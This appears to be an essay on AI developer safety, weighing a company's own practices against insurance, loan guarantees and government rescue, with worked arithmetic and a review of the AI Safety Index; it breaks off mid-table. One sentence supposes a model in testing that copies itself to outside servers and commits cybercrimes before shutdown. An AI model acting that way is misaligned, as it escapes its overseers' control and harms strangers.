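# How much of a frontier AI developer's safety comes from its own practices, and how much from outside backstops

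## Preventing harm and paying for it: the terms and the arithmetic

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. These models now write and run software with little supervision, so a fault, theft or misuse can hurt people who never bought anything from the company. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, in April 2026 Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Two kinds of protection are possible. The developer can take care, which makes harm rarer or smaller, and somebody can pay for harm after it happens.

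Standalone practices are what the developer itself does to make harm less likely or less severe. It tests its models, guards them against theft, monitors their use, limits their release, and sometimes decides to stop. An external backstop is a rule or party outside the developer that pays for, absorbs or shifts losses after a failure.

Suppose a baker on the ground floor of an apartment house cleans the flue, checks the wiring and switches the ovens off at night. These standalone practices make a fire less likely. She also has an external backstop, a liability policy that replaces some of what the tenants upstairs lose if a fire spreads. If her habits didn't depend on the policy, we could value the practices and the policy separately and add the two together. But she may clean the flue less often if she knows the insurer will pay, and an insurer that knows this may send someone to inspect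 the flue.

### Who pays, and in what order

A court or a statute usually settles first whether the developer owes anything. Under negligence, a company has a duty to pay only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability it must pay for the harm it caused, whether or not it was careless. A large loss then tends to pass down a line of payers:

1. The insurer pays up to the limit of the policy, except where an exclusion (policy wording that removes a kind of loss from cover) applies.
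2. The company pays the rest from its own cash. If it has set money aside for losses instead of buying cover, it practises self-insurance.
3. Shareholders lose as the company's value falls. They can lose everything they put in, but in a limited company nobody can make them put in more.
4. A guarantor pays if it has given a guarantee, that is, a promise to pay if the company does not. In some industries a common pool of the companies' money does the same job.
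5. The government pays, either because a law obliges it to or because it chooses a rescue.
6. The victims bear whatever is left.

Insurers come first because they pay the most. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites estimates that liability insurers make about 90 per cent of all payments to tort victims, the people the law compensates for a wrong. The company's own cash fits the list less well because it is not an external backstop, though it can also compensate victims. The distinction between internal and external money is even less clear when the cash comes from investors. *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (EconoFact, 2026) reports that some AI companies that could not buy enough cover have considered "self-insuring" by earmarking investor funds.

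Contracts and statutes can change the order in which parties pay for a loss. Almost every American state set up a trust fund for leaking underground fuel tanks. According to the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality, these funds reimburse a tank owner only for costs above a co-payment or deductible, which the owner pays first. Losses can also exceed what one payer can cover and pass to the next. Zeckhauser, in the *Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*, describes how the collapse of American savings and loan institutions damaged the solvency of the deposit-insurance pool and burdened the federal budget for decades.

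The list holds only if each payer still has money when its turn comes, which is doubtful if the same event ruins both the developer and its guarantor. A company may also be judgment-proof, meaning it owes more in damages than it can pay, and the damages it can't pay give it no reason to be careful.

### What cover does to a company's care

A backstop's most visible function is to compensate victims. It can also change how much care the company takes beforehand, and it can prevent harm itself, as when a fire insurer's inspector finds a blocked flue that a baker had missed.

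Economists have separated prevention from payment since *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972). In the paper, self-protection lowers the chance of a loss, while market insurance covers part of the cost without changing that chance. Self-insurance is a person's own effort to make the loss smaller, such as installing a sprinkler, rather than the cash reserve that businesses mean by the word. A developer's standalone practices include both self-protection and self-insurance. Good security makes theft of the model less likely, and a limited release exposes fewer people to harm if something goes wrong.

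Their model is short enough to set out, here in the notation of the blog Healthcare Economist. A person with income I faces a loss L with probability p(e), where e is the money spent on care and p falls as e rises. U is the value she puts on the money she ends up with. Without insurance she chooses e to make this sum as large as possible:

[1 − p(e)] · U(I − e) + p(e) · U(I − L − e)

Now let her buy cover. In a good year she pays a premium of s · π(e), and after a loss she receives s. That leaves her with G = I − e − s·π(e) in a good year and B = I − e − L + s in a bad one, and she now maximises:

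p(e) · U(B) + [1 − p(e)] · U(G)

Insurance cover has two opposite effects on e, the amount she spends on care. It narrows the gap between a good year and a bad one, so she gains less by avoiding the bad one. But if the price of cover, π, falls when she spends more on care, care saves her money in every good year.

Suppose the insurer charges a fair price, so that it breaks even on average, and the policy covers her whole loss. How much she spends on care then depends on whether the insurer can observe e. If it can, and charges accordingly, she chooses e so that −p′(e) · L = 1. She spends until the last dollar lowers the expected loss by one dollar, as she would if she bore the whole loss herself and were risk-neutral. If the insurer can't observe e, her premium doesn't change with her care, and a year with a loss costs her no more than a year without one, so her best choice is to spend nothing.

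Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Insurance can cause it, and so can the expectation of a government bailout, in which case Trout calls it "charity hazard". An expected bailout is worse in one respect, because nobody charges the company a premium for it. Ehrlich and Yin write in *The Problem of the Uninsured* (2012), as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *How many self insure?*, that insurance and self-protection can be substitutes or complements, depending on whether insurers monitor people's efforts and reward them with lower premiums. They thought such monitoring and rewards unlikely under ordinary health policies, which charge everyone in a community much the same.

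Commercial insurers have more ways to monitor policyholders and influence their behavior. Trout lists deductibles that leave the policyholder with part of the loss, premiums set for each company, monitoring, safety standards as a condition of cover, and refusal to pay claims when the policyholder has broken the terms. Some insurers also work on safety directly, as American car insurers do by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates vehicles for crashworthiness. The Cato Institute has published the stronger claim that private insurers already replace or supplement government standard-setting and safety monitoring, and may raise social welfare by doing so. But critics whom Trout cites point to insurers that underpriced risk to win market share, or that encouraged policyholders to comply superficially and hide information to escape liability.

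Trout argues that insurance reduces harm when the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard that the cover creates, and he calls the surplus a "net regulatory effect". He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in the answer, though he says it did not fund the research. By his argument, insurance has less effect, good or bad, when a product hurts the people who buy it, because customers already punish the maker. Insurers have more room to reduce harm when an accident is rare, very large and falls on strangers, since customers then put less pressure on the maker. His example for AI is a model still in testing that copies itself to outside servers and commits serious cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down.

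Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, measured what happened when a state closed its assurance fund for fuel tanks and tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Leaks fell by more than 20 per cent. In one state that came to over 3,000 avoided releases in eight years, and more than $400 million in avoided cleanup costs and environmental harm. They attribute the drop to private insurers giving owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks in time. In the 2011 journal version, Yin and colleagues describe 14 years of data on individual facilities, and note that pricing by risk is common among private insurers and rare in government programmes. This is good evidence that the design of a backstop changes behaviour, but it compares one kind of cover with another, so it doesn't show whether tanks with private insurance leak less than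 tanks with no cover. A fuel tank is also much easier to inspect and price than an AI model whose abilities change every few months.

### The arithmetic of one failure

Two formulas distinguish preventing harm from paying for it. Let p be the yearly probability of a failure, L the harm it would cause, and R the amount others would pay to compensate the victims.

Expected harm = pL

Uncompensated loss = p(L − R)

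Expected harm is the probability of a failure times the size of the harm, regardless of who pays. Uncompensated loss is the part of expected harm for which nobody compensates the victims. A hypothetical developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of a failure that does $20 billion of harm and, for simplicity, is assumed to be unable to pay any of it. An insurer then offers the developer $5 billion of cover, and the developer may respond in various ways.

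| Case | p | R | Expected harm, pL | Repaid by others, pR | Uncompensated loss, p(L − R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 2% | 0 | $400m | 0 | $400m |
| Cover, same care | 2% | $5bn | $400m | $100m | $300m |
| Cover, less care | 3% | $5bn | $600m | $150m | $450m |
| Cover, better controls | 1.5% | $5bn | $300m | $75m | $225m |

If the developer takes the same care as before, the insurance policy shifts $100 million a year in losses from the victims to the insurer but prevents no harm. If being insured makes the developer less careful, expected harm rises by half, and the victims end up $50 million a year worse off than with no insurance, even after payouts. If the insurer requires better controls, both expected harm and the victims' losses after payouts fall.

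Victims as a group are worse off than before only if p exceeds 2.67 per cent, the point at which $15 billion of unrepaid harm again costs them $400 million a year. Between 2 and 2.67 per cent, they bear less than before even though more harm occurs, so anyone who looks only at compensation would call this an improvement.

The column of repayments also gives the fair premium, at which the insurer breaks even before its own expenses. An insurer that priced the policy at $100 million and did not notice the slackening would lose $50 million a year. Even a correctly priced policy rewards the developer for only part of the harm it prevents. Cutting p from 2 to 1.5 per cent saves the insured developer $25 million in premium but reduces expected harm by $100 million. Controls that achieved this for $50 million a year would be worth having, but the premium discount would not cover their cost. The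 insurer would have no financial reason to insist on them either, because its premium income and expected payout would both fall by $25 million.

Subtracting R from L counts a dollar repaid as a dollar of harm undone. That is about right for a ruined server, but a payment to the family of someone who has died raises R without undoing a matching part of L. When the harm includes deaths, p(L − R) understates what the victims bear. Cook and Graham developed a separate theory of insurance for irreplaceable goods, which have no perfect substitute on any market, because the ordinary theory covers only things that the market values properly.

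### Splitting the change in two

In the slack case, the uncompensated loss rose from $400 million to $450 million. The split of that $50 million between the backstop and the developer's behaviour depends on which is counted first.

The sizes of the repayment and behaviour effects depend on which is counted first. If repayment is counted first, cover cuts the loss from $400 million to $300 million at the old 2 per cent (−$100 million), and the company's reduced care then raises it to $450 million (+$150 million). If behaviour is counted first, reduced care raises the loss from $400 million to $600 million without cover (+$200 million), and cover then cuts it to $450 million (−$150 million). Both calculations are correct and give a net increase of $50 million. The effects differ in size because the formula multiplies p by what remains unpaid, so a policy is worth more to the victims of a careless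 company than to those of a careful one.

In real data, the effect of one factor can depend far more strongly on another. Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, recalls his earlier work on incomes in East Germany after reunification in 1990. Unemployment rose steeply, and the income gap between people with and without jobs widened. Adding the higher unemployment to the nearly socialist income structure of 1990 has almost no effect on the income distribution, while adding it to the income structure of a few years later has an extreme effect.

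A common remedy is to compute the result for every order and take the average. Statisticians call this a Shapley decomposition, after a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain. Shorrocks (2013) built a general framework on it in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*. Biewen prefers to report each factor's effect alone and show the remainder as an interaction.

| Method | Repayment | Behaviour | Interaction | Total |
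|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment counted first | −$100m | +$150m | none shown | +$50m |
| Behaviour counted first | −$150m | +$200m | none shown | +$50m |
| Shapley average | −$125m | +$175m | none shown | +$50m |
| Separate interaction term | −$100m | +$200m | −$50m | +$50m |

The interaction of −$50 million is the $5 billion of cover multiplied by the extra percentage point of risk. It exists only when cover and carelessness are both present. The Shapley method gives half of it to each side, which is even-handed but has no deeper justification. Lewontin (1974), in *Annotation*, a paper on separating genetic from environmental causes, gave the classic example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count the bricks each has laid, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to measure their shares of the wall.

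A Shapley split does not show what caused a change in the victims' loss, although its parts add up to the total, do not depend on the order of the changes, and are the same for anyone who uses the same formula and the same start and end points. In the slack case, the developer became careless because it had cover. Without cover, p would have stayed at 2 per cent and the victims' loss at $400 million, so the backstop caused the entire increase, including the $175 million that the split attributes to the developer's behaviour. The case with better controls has the same flaw, this time in the developer's favour. The loss falls by $175 million, and the split attributes half of that, $87.5 million, to repayment and half to behaviour, although the developer improved its controls only because the insurer demanded it.

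The share of a developer's safety credited to its own practices also depends on how likely the company is assumed to be to fail without them. Suppose that chance is 10 per cent a year. Reducing it to 2 per cent and adding $5 billion of insurance cover lowers the expected uncompensated loss from $2 billion to $300 million a year, and the Shapley method credits about 82 per cent of the reduction to the practices. If the chance of failure without them is only 4 per cent, their share drops to 70 per cent, even though the company's practices and insurance are the same.

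Biewen notes that breaking one factor into several may change the shares of the others. Suppose the 2 per cent is a 20 per cent chance that attackers get in times a 10 per cent chance that monitoring misses them, and the slack company lets these rise to 25 and 12 per cent. The totals are unchanged, but with three factors instead of two, the share of repayment moves from −$125 million to about −$124 million. The difference is small here but could be larger with more factors or larger changes.

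All four methods in the table above use the same four numbers. At 2 per cent, the victims' loss is $400 million without cover and $300 million with it, and at 3 per cent it is $600 million without cover and $450 million with it. These numbers are more informative than any split computed from them. An outsider can observe at most one of them, the loss under the developer's actual risk and cover. Estimating the others requires comparing companies that differ in only one respect, such as the tank owners who had to change from a state fund to a private insurer.

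## Anthropic's chip loans: one borrower, with and without a guarantor

Loans for Anthropic's chips come close to allowing such a comparison. In June 2026 investors put up about $35 billion to buy AI chips for Anthropic to use. Broadcom, which helps design the chips, has promised to cover losses on most of that money if Anthropic does not pay. Repayment of the rest depends on Anthropic. Both groups of lenders financed the same chips in the same month, so part of the difference between their interest rates is the value of an external backstop. But the loans also differ in who is repaid first, and Broadcom's own fortunes depend on customers like Anthropic.

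### Standalone and supported ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its lenders in full and on time. The S&P and Fitch scale runs from AAA down to D. Ratings of BBB− and above are "investment grade", which many pension funds and insurers require, and ratings of BB+ and below are speculative, or junk. Moody's uses its own letters for the same steps.

When a borrower has a parent company or a government behind it, credit rating agencies work in two stages. They first judge the borrower as if no rescue would come. S&P calls the result a stand-alone credit profile, Moody's a baseline credit assessment and Fitch, for banks, a viability rating. All three leave out extraordinary support, such as emergency cash, but include the ordinary benefits of the relationship, such as steady orders or routine funding. This distinction would be hard to draw for Anthropic.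 According to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), the company has the option to borrow another $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google, all of which also supply it.

The second stage adds the support. S&P usually raises the rating by a number of steps, or notches, depending on how able and willing the supporter is to help. It gives a subsidiary that it considers core to a group the group's rating. Fitch assesses a bank's viability and its likely support separately and normally uses the higher of the two. In many such cases, Moody's estimates the chance that the borrower and its supporter both default.

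### When both fail

Moody's calls its method joint-default analysis. A lender with a full guarantee loses money only if the borrower and the guarantor both fail. Let b be the borrower's yearly chance of default, g the guarantor's, and w a weight between 0 and 1 for how far the two failures go together. The chance that both fail is:

J = (1 − w) · b · g + w · min(b, g)

The first part is the chance that both parties fail if their failures are independent. The second is the chance if the failures are as dependent as possible, so that the stronger party fails only when the weaker one does. For example, a borrower might have a 5 per cent chance of default and a guarantor a 1 per cent chance.

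| Weight w | Chance that both fail | Guarantor's chance of failing once the borrower has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.05% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.145% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.525% | 10.5% |
| 1 (fully dependent) | 1% | 20% |

At a weight of one half, the lender's risk is 0.525 per cent, more than ten times what it would be under independence, even though neither company is more likely to default on its own. Even a weight of one tenth nearly triples the risk. The guarantee still helps a great deal, since the risk without it is 5 per cent, but multiplying the two companies' default probabilities would understate the risk that remains. The lender also has to judge what weight to use, because a given pair of companies has usually never defaulted before.

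A guarantor has a legal duty to pay, but a parent company or a government may only be expected to help. If s is the probability that the parent or government helps, the lender's risk is (1 − s) · b + s · J. With an even chance of support and a weight of one half, the lender's risk on the 5 per cent borrower falls to about 2.8 per cent.

### The two chip deals

A company set up for the purpose, not Anthropic, takes out the loans, buys racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders. Senior lenders have first claim on the payments and the chips, and junior lenders collect only after them.

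In June, Broadcom (2026) announced the $35 billion deal with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone as the start of a programme to finance computing capacity for AI developers including Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Paypers, which cites the Financial Times, banks bought about $6 billion of senior notes at one percentage point above US Treasury rates, other investors took $24 billion of senior debt at 5.75 per cent, and $4.5 billion of junior debt has no support from Broadcom. Broadcom's quarterly report put its maximum exposure at $29 billion. Broadcom's support lasts for the five-year leases, and its exposure grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays.

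The junior lenders get 8.5 per cent, according to *Anthropic Secures BB+ Credit Rating as Wall Street Prepares $60 Billion*, a summary of press reports by the cryptocurrency site CoinGape. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller rival of the big three, rated the junior debt BB+ in June, one notch below investment grade. KBRA had Anthropic's revenue, adjusted operating income and internal forecasts, but it lacked the data for a full financial model and used a risk-scoring system instead. So the closest thing to a published standalone rating of Anthropic is based on figures that the company selected.

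A larger deal followed in October, when Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion in financing for more Broadcom chips. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) put the senior part at about $43.5 billion.

| | June deal | October deal |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $35bn | $63bn |
| Senior debt with Broadcom's support | about $30bn | about $43.5bn |
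| Broadcom's maximum exposure | $29bn | about $43bn |
| Junior debt | about $4.5bn | about $18bn |
| Reported junior rate | 8.5% | over 10% |
| Junior rating | BB+ (KBRA) | BB+ (KBRA), BB (Morningstar DBRS) |

The October figures for the junior debt come from CoinGape's *Blackstone Warns Anthropic Could Receive High Junk Credit Rating Following IPO*. The amounts in the press accounts don't add up exactly to $63 billion. KBRA gave the junior debt of both deals the same grade, but lenders wanted at least 1.5 percentage points more in October because interest rates had risen and banks had grown nervous about AI companies.

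Broadcom's October promise is narrower than an ordinary guarantee. IBTimes Australia's *Broadcom Stock Tumbles 7% as Redburn Downgrade Flags $43 Billion AI Backstop* reports from Broadcom's filing that if Anthropic defaults, Broadcom pays the gap between 72.5 per cent of the outstanding lease amount and the racks' sale price. Broadcom's maximum payment is $43 billion, which implies that the outstanding lease amount peaks at about $59 billion. The promise doesn't cover the other 27.5 per cent, about $16 billion at the peak. If Anthropic defaulted at the peak, Broadcom would owe $18 billion if the racks sold for $25 billion, and $38 billion if they sold for $5 billion.

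Moody's, S&P and Fitch had published no rating of Anthropic by late October. In November, after Anthropic's share sale, the Wall Street Journal reported that bond-fund managers expected a grade in the double-B range (cited in Hindustan Times, 2026). The Financial Times reported that Blackstone had earlier expected investment grade and then told investors to expect less (summarised in EconoTimes' *FT*, 2026). Blackstone's lower forecast deserves some weight, because its funds had put $9 billion into the October junior debt and it had little to gain from understating Anthropic's creditworthiness.

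The grade matters to Anthropic partly because American investment-grade companies borrow in a market of $8.6 trillion, compared with about $1.7 trillion for junk bonds, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*. The Business Times reports that Anthropic's $15 billion bank credit line also has guarantees and collateral that end if two of the three big agencies rate the company investment grade. That clause gives Anthropic a reason to become creditworthy on its own, which a permanent guarantee would not.

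Rating agencies also face pressure over the standalone grade. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, an opinion piece from September, cites a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs were lobbying agencies to give Anthropic and OpenAI investment-grade ratings after listing. Morgan Stanley leads the group behind Anthropic's credit line and helped arrange the October senior loans.

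### What the 2.75 points pay for

In the June deal, the junior lenders charge 8.5 per cent and the larger senior group charges 5.75 per cent. On $24 billion, the 2.75-point difference comes to $660 million a year. Not all of it can be attributed to Broadcom's guarantee, because junior lenders are repaid last and would want more interest than senior ones even without the guarantee.

Expected losses make the problem plain. Suppose, as before, that the borrower defaults with a chance of 5 per cent and both companies fail together with a chance of 0.525 per cent. Suppose also that in a default senior lenders lose 40 per cent of their money and junior lenders 80 per cent. These are the yearly expected losses, as a share of the loan:

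| | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantor | 2.00% | 4.00% |
| Full guarantee | 0.21% | 0.42% |

Market data cover only two of the four cells, junior debt without a guarantor and senior debt with one, which differ by 3.79 points. If we move to senior debt first and then add the guarantee, seniority accounts for 2.00 points and the guarantor for 1.79. If we add the guarantee first, the guarantor accounts for 3.58 points and seniority for only 0.21. The same dependence on order undermined the split between a developer's behaviour and its insurance. A senior loan to Anthropic without Broadcom's guarantee, on otherwise equal terms, would fill one of the missing cells, but neither deal includes one.

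The gap in rates also reflects other differences. Junior notes are a small, unfamiliar issue that fewer investors can buy, so lenders charge more. The junior rate also doesn't reflect only Anthropic's own promise to pay, because junior lenders have a second claim on the chips. One of the remedies Broadcom lists for a default is to take over the lease, which might keep payments going to junior lenders too.

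The gap between the two rates also depends on when it is measured. Before the June deal closed, Semafor's *Anthropic needs a co-signer* reported talk of 4.75 to 5 per cent for the senior debt, which Broadcom backed, and 8.75 to 9 per cent for the rest, a gap of about four points. In the reported final terms, the gap is more than a point narrower. The senior rate is consistent with lenders having judged Broadcom's credit rather than Anthropic's, and Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that the senior borrowing costs reflected Broadcom's own creditworthiness.

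### A guarantor that sells to its borrower

Broadcom earns money when Anthropic takes its chips. This gives Broadcom a good reason to offer the guarantee, but also makes the two companies more likely to get into financial trouble at the same time.

If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could owe money to the senior lenders, lose future orders, and have to sell used racks, probably into a weak market. A rival that had taken Anthropic's customers might want the racks, but few buyers would if customers everywhere had stopped paying enough for AI. In that case, Broadcom's payment under the 72.5 per cent formula would be largest just when its own sales were falling. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic* points out that newer chips that do the same work more cheaply could also push down the price of the racks.

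Broadcom reported that five end customers brought in about 45 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to May 2026, and warned that losing any of them could seriously harm it. In the following quarter, AI chips made up about 56 per cent of its revenue. IBTimes Australia reports that the June and October promises total up to about $72 billion if they are separate, which Broadcom has not confirmed, and that the company had about $24 billion in cash at the start of August. Broadcom is reportedly also considering more than $50 billion of financing to help OpenAI buy chips. A second borrower would spread the risk if the two labs' troubles were unrelated, but a general fall in demand for AI would hurt both.

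Several facts make Broadcom's exposure less worrying. The company generated almost $14 billion of free cash flow in a single quarter, its exposure should fall to zero over five years of lease payments, and the maximum exposure assumes that the racks are worth nothing. Broadcom considers a payout improbable, though it has a commercial interest in selling the chips. According to Khaleej Times, Moody's described Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that risk would grow if it did several such deals in a short time.

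Traders had already begun to charge for the risk. Asianet Newsable's *AVGO Stock Slips Nearly 3%*, citing Bloomberg data, reports that the price of insuring Broadcom's debt against default for five years rose by 28 basis points, or 0.28 percentage points a year, in August 2026, while Broadcom was negotiating the second deal. If lenders lose 60 per cent in a default, as is commonly assumed, the rise corresponds to almost half a percentage point more default risk each year, though some of it may be extra compensation for bearing risk. If the guarantor's chance of default in the earlier example rises from 1 to 1.5 per cent and the weight stays at one half, the chance that both fail rises from 0.525 to about 0.79 per cent. The insurance price reflects only Broadcom's own chance of failing, not how likely it is to fail at the same time as Anthropic, which is what the senior lenders most need to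 know.

The bond insurers of 2008 are the standard warning about guarantors. Semafor notes that Ambac and MBIA lent their AAA ratings to more than $1 trillion of debt before the financial crisis. When losses mounted and the rating agencies downgraded the insurers, the bonds they had insured lost their high ratings too. Ambac and MBIA had insured many securities that depended on the same housing market, so the claims came at the same time.

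A supplier doesn't need to sign a guarantee to become dependent in this way. In September 2025 Moody's flagged the risk in Oracle's $300 billion of new AI contracts, most of it reportedly from OpenAI. Its analysts called Oracle's data-centre programme effectively one of the largest project financings in the world, according to Cyprus Mail's *Oracle’s AI deals bring revenue potential but raise credit concerns* (2025). If the customer fails, a supplier that has signed a guarantee must pay what it guaranteed as well as losing the sales.

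Guarantees may also lead lenders to scrutinize borrowers less. Some banks considered leaving the October deal as doubts about AI companies grew. *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*, a wallstreetONLINE article citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, called them over the final weekend and offered higher interest and wider guarantees. The banks stayed, although the new terms had not made Anthropic itself a safer borrower, and Broadcom now has a stronger reason than they do to monitor it.

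### A rescue that nobody has promised

Governments can support borrowers without a formal guarantee. If lenders believe a government would save a bank because its collapse would damage everyone else, they accept a lower rate, which gives the bank an advantage over its competitors. The government almost never fails, so in the formula above the lender's risk is roughly (1 − s) · b. To its lenders, a bank with a 5 per cent chance of failing without support and an even chance of rescue is about as risky as a bank with a 2.5 per cent chance of failing and no prospect of rescue.

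Economists cannot observe s, so they estimate the advantage indirectly. One way uses the agencies' two rating stages. *Quantifying structural subsidy values for systemically important financial institutions* (Ueda and Weder di Mauro, 2013) converts the part of banks' ratings that came from expected state support into interest rates. It estimates the advantage at about 60 basis points at the end of 2007 and 80 at the end of 2009. On $100 billion of debt, 60 basis points save a bank $600 million a year.

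Comparing the bond yields of large and small financial companies, after adjusting for risk, gives lower figures in normal times. In *The End of Market Discipline?*, Acharya, Anginer and Warburton found an average gap of about 30 basis points for the largest American institutions between 1990 and 2012, with a peak above 100 in the financial crisis. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2014 estimated the total subsidy in 2011–12 at roughly $15 billion to $70 billion in the United States and $90 billion to $300 billion in the euro area. Such wide ranges are typical because every method relies on a guess about what the banks would have paid if no one had expected a rescue.

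The advantage can also disappear. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office ran 42 statistical models of bond costs. In all of them, large bank holding companies borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009, but in more than half they paid more in 2011 through 2013. Between those periods, Congress tightened the rules for winding up failed banks and markets calmed, so the models don't show whether lenders no longer expected rescues or were just less worried that banks would fail.

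In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped for financing from banks, private equity and perhaps government, and spoke of a federal backstop that would guarantee the loans for its chips. She withdrew the remark within hours, writing that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the United States had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

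Sacks has a point about customers, who could switch to another model more easily than depositors can leave a collapsing bank. His argument is weaker for lenders and suppliers. A failed lab would leave unpaid leases, idle chips and a bill for its guarantors, and whatever caused the failure might also have put other labs in difficulty. Governments have also ruled out rescues and later granted them. The denials therefore lower s by an unknown amount. Measuring that amount would require bonds issued by the labs and standalone ratings from the big agencies, the same kinds of data that the bank studies had for banks.

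### From loans to safety

Anyone who grades AI developers would benefit from two practices of the rating agencies. The agencies assess a company without its supporters before adding them, and they publish the steps. They also check whether a supporter could still pay when the company needed it. An insurer that covers five developers with similar models has the same problem as Ambac, and the formula for joint default shows how quickly shared causes reduce the benefit of a second payer.

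The numbers in credit ratings do not carry over to AI safety. A default has a fairly settled definition, such as a missed payment or a bankruptcy, so agencies can count defaults. Speculative-grade companies have defaulted at a long-run average of roughly 4 per cent a year, and a decade of records is enough to check whether BB borrowers failed more often than BBB ones. An AI catastrophe has no agreed definition, and there is no record of past ones from which to calculate a rate. A grader who assigned 5 per cent to a developer and a weight of one half to its insurer could not find out if both were wrong.

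A credit rating also measures only the risk to lenders, and a developer can repay every lender while its products hurt strangers who never manage to sue. Delaying a profitable model for more testing lowers expected harm, but it can hurt the developer's credit rating because it leaves less revenue to pay the leases. With cheap credit, the developer can get more chips, which may allow it to train more capable models sooner. The remedies that Broadcom describes concern missed payments and the resale of racks.

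Suppose Anthropic caused a disaster and could not pay the damages. The racks belong to the company that leases them out, so the victims could not ordinarily claim them. Broadcom might have to pay as much as $43 billion under the October deal, but all of it would be for the lenders' benefit and would not change the victims' uncompensated loss.

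## The AI Safety Index: grading companies on their own practices

Credit rating agencies first grade a borrower as if nobody would rescue it. The nearest equivalent for AI safety is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gives companies letter grades twice a year for how responsibly they develop and deploy AI. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The grades are for the companies' own practices, but they partly reflect laws, ownership rules and outside testing. Most of the evidence comes from what the companies publish about themselves.

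### How the grading works

The July edition covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese firms Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and the French firm Mistral. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators until June 3, 2026, using company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also sent each company a survey, which five answered.

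Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains. Reviewers graded only the domains they knew, on a scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and judged each company against an absolute standard rather than against the other companies. They could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

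| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− |
| Current harms (9) | B− | C | C | D− | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B− | C+ | C | C− | D |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C− | D+ | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D |
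| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Small differences in score mean little. OpenAI fell from 2.31 points in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) to 2.28 in the July edition, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. One passage of the July edition still calls the lower score a C+. Two reviewers left the panel between the two editions and one joined, which could easily move an average by 0.03 points. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

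The index's comments on risk assessment are more informative than its letter grades. No company had tested the models under review with a human uplift trial, which is a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing relates to use inside the company, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. No company scored above D+ in existential safety, the domain that covers keeping control of far more capable systems.

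### What companies commit to in writing

A narrower study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve safety frameworks, the public policies in which companies set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. The study, done for the research nonprofit SaferAI, rated each company from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

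Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and OpenAI second with 33. G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, got 24 per cent, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. The median was 18. The researchers also scored a hypothetical company with the best commitment found on each criterion, and it got 54 per cent. Most companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying their competitors, but they would still fall far short of the standard.

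Several of the gaps are directly relevant to expected harm. No company defined the risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would make it stop. No company had a real process for finding unknown kinds of risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and all twelve scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

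### Whose protection earns the grade

The index's indicators mix several kinds of protection. Here is a sample, sorted by where the protection comes from.

| Source of protection | Indicators in the index |
|---|---|
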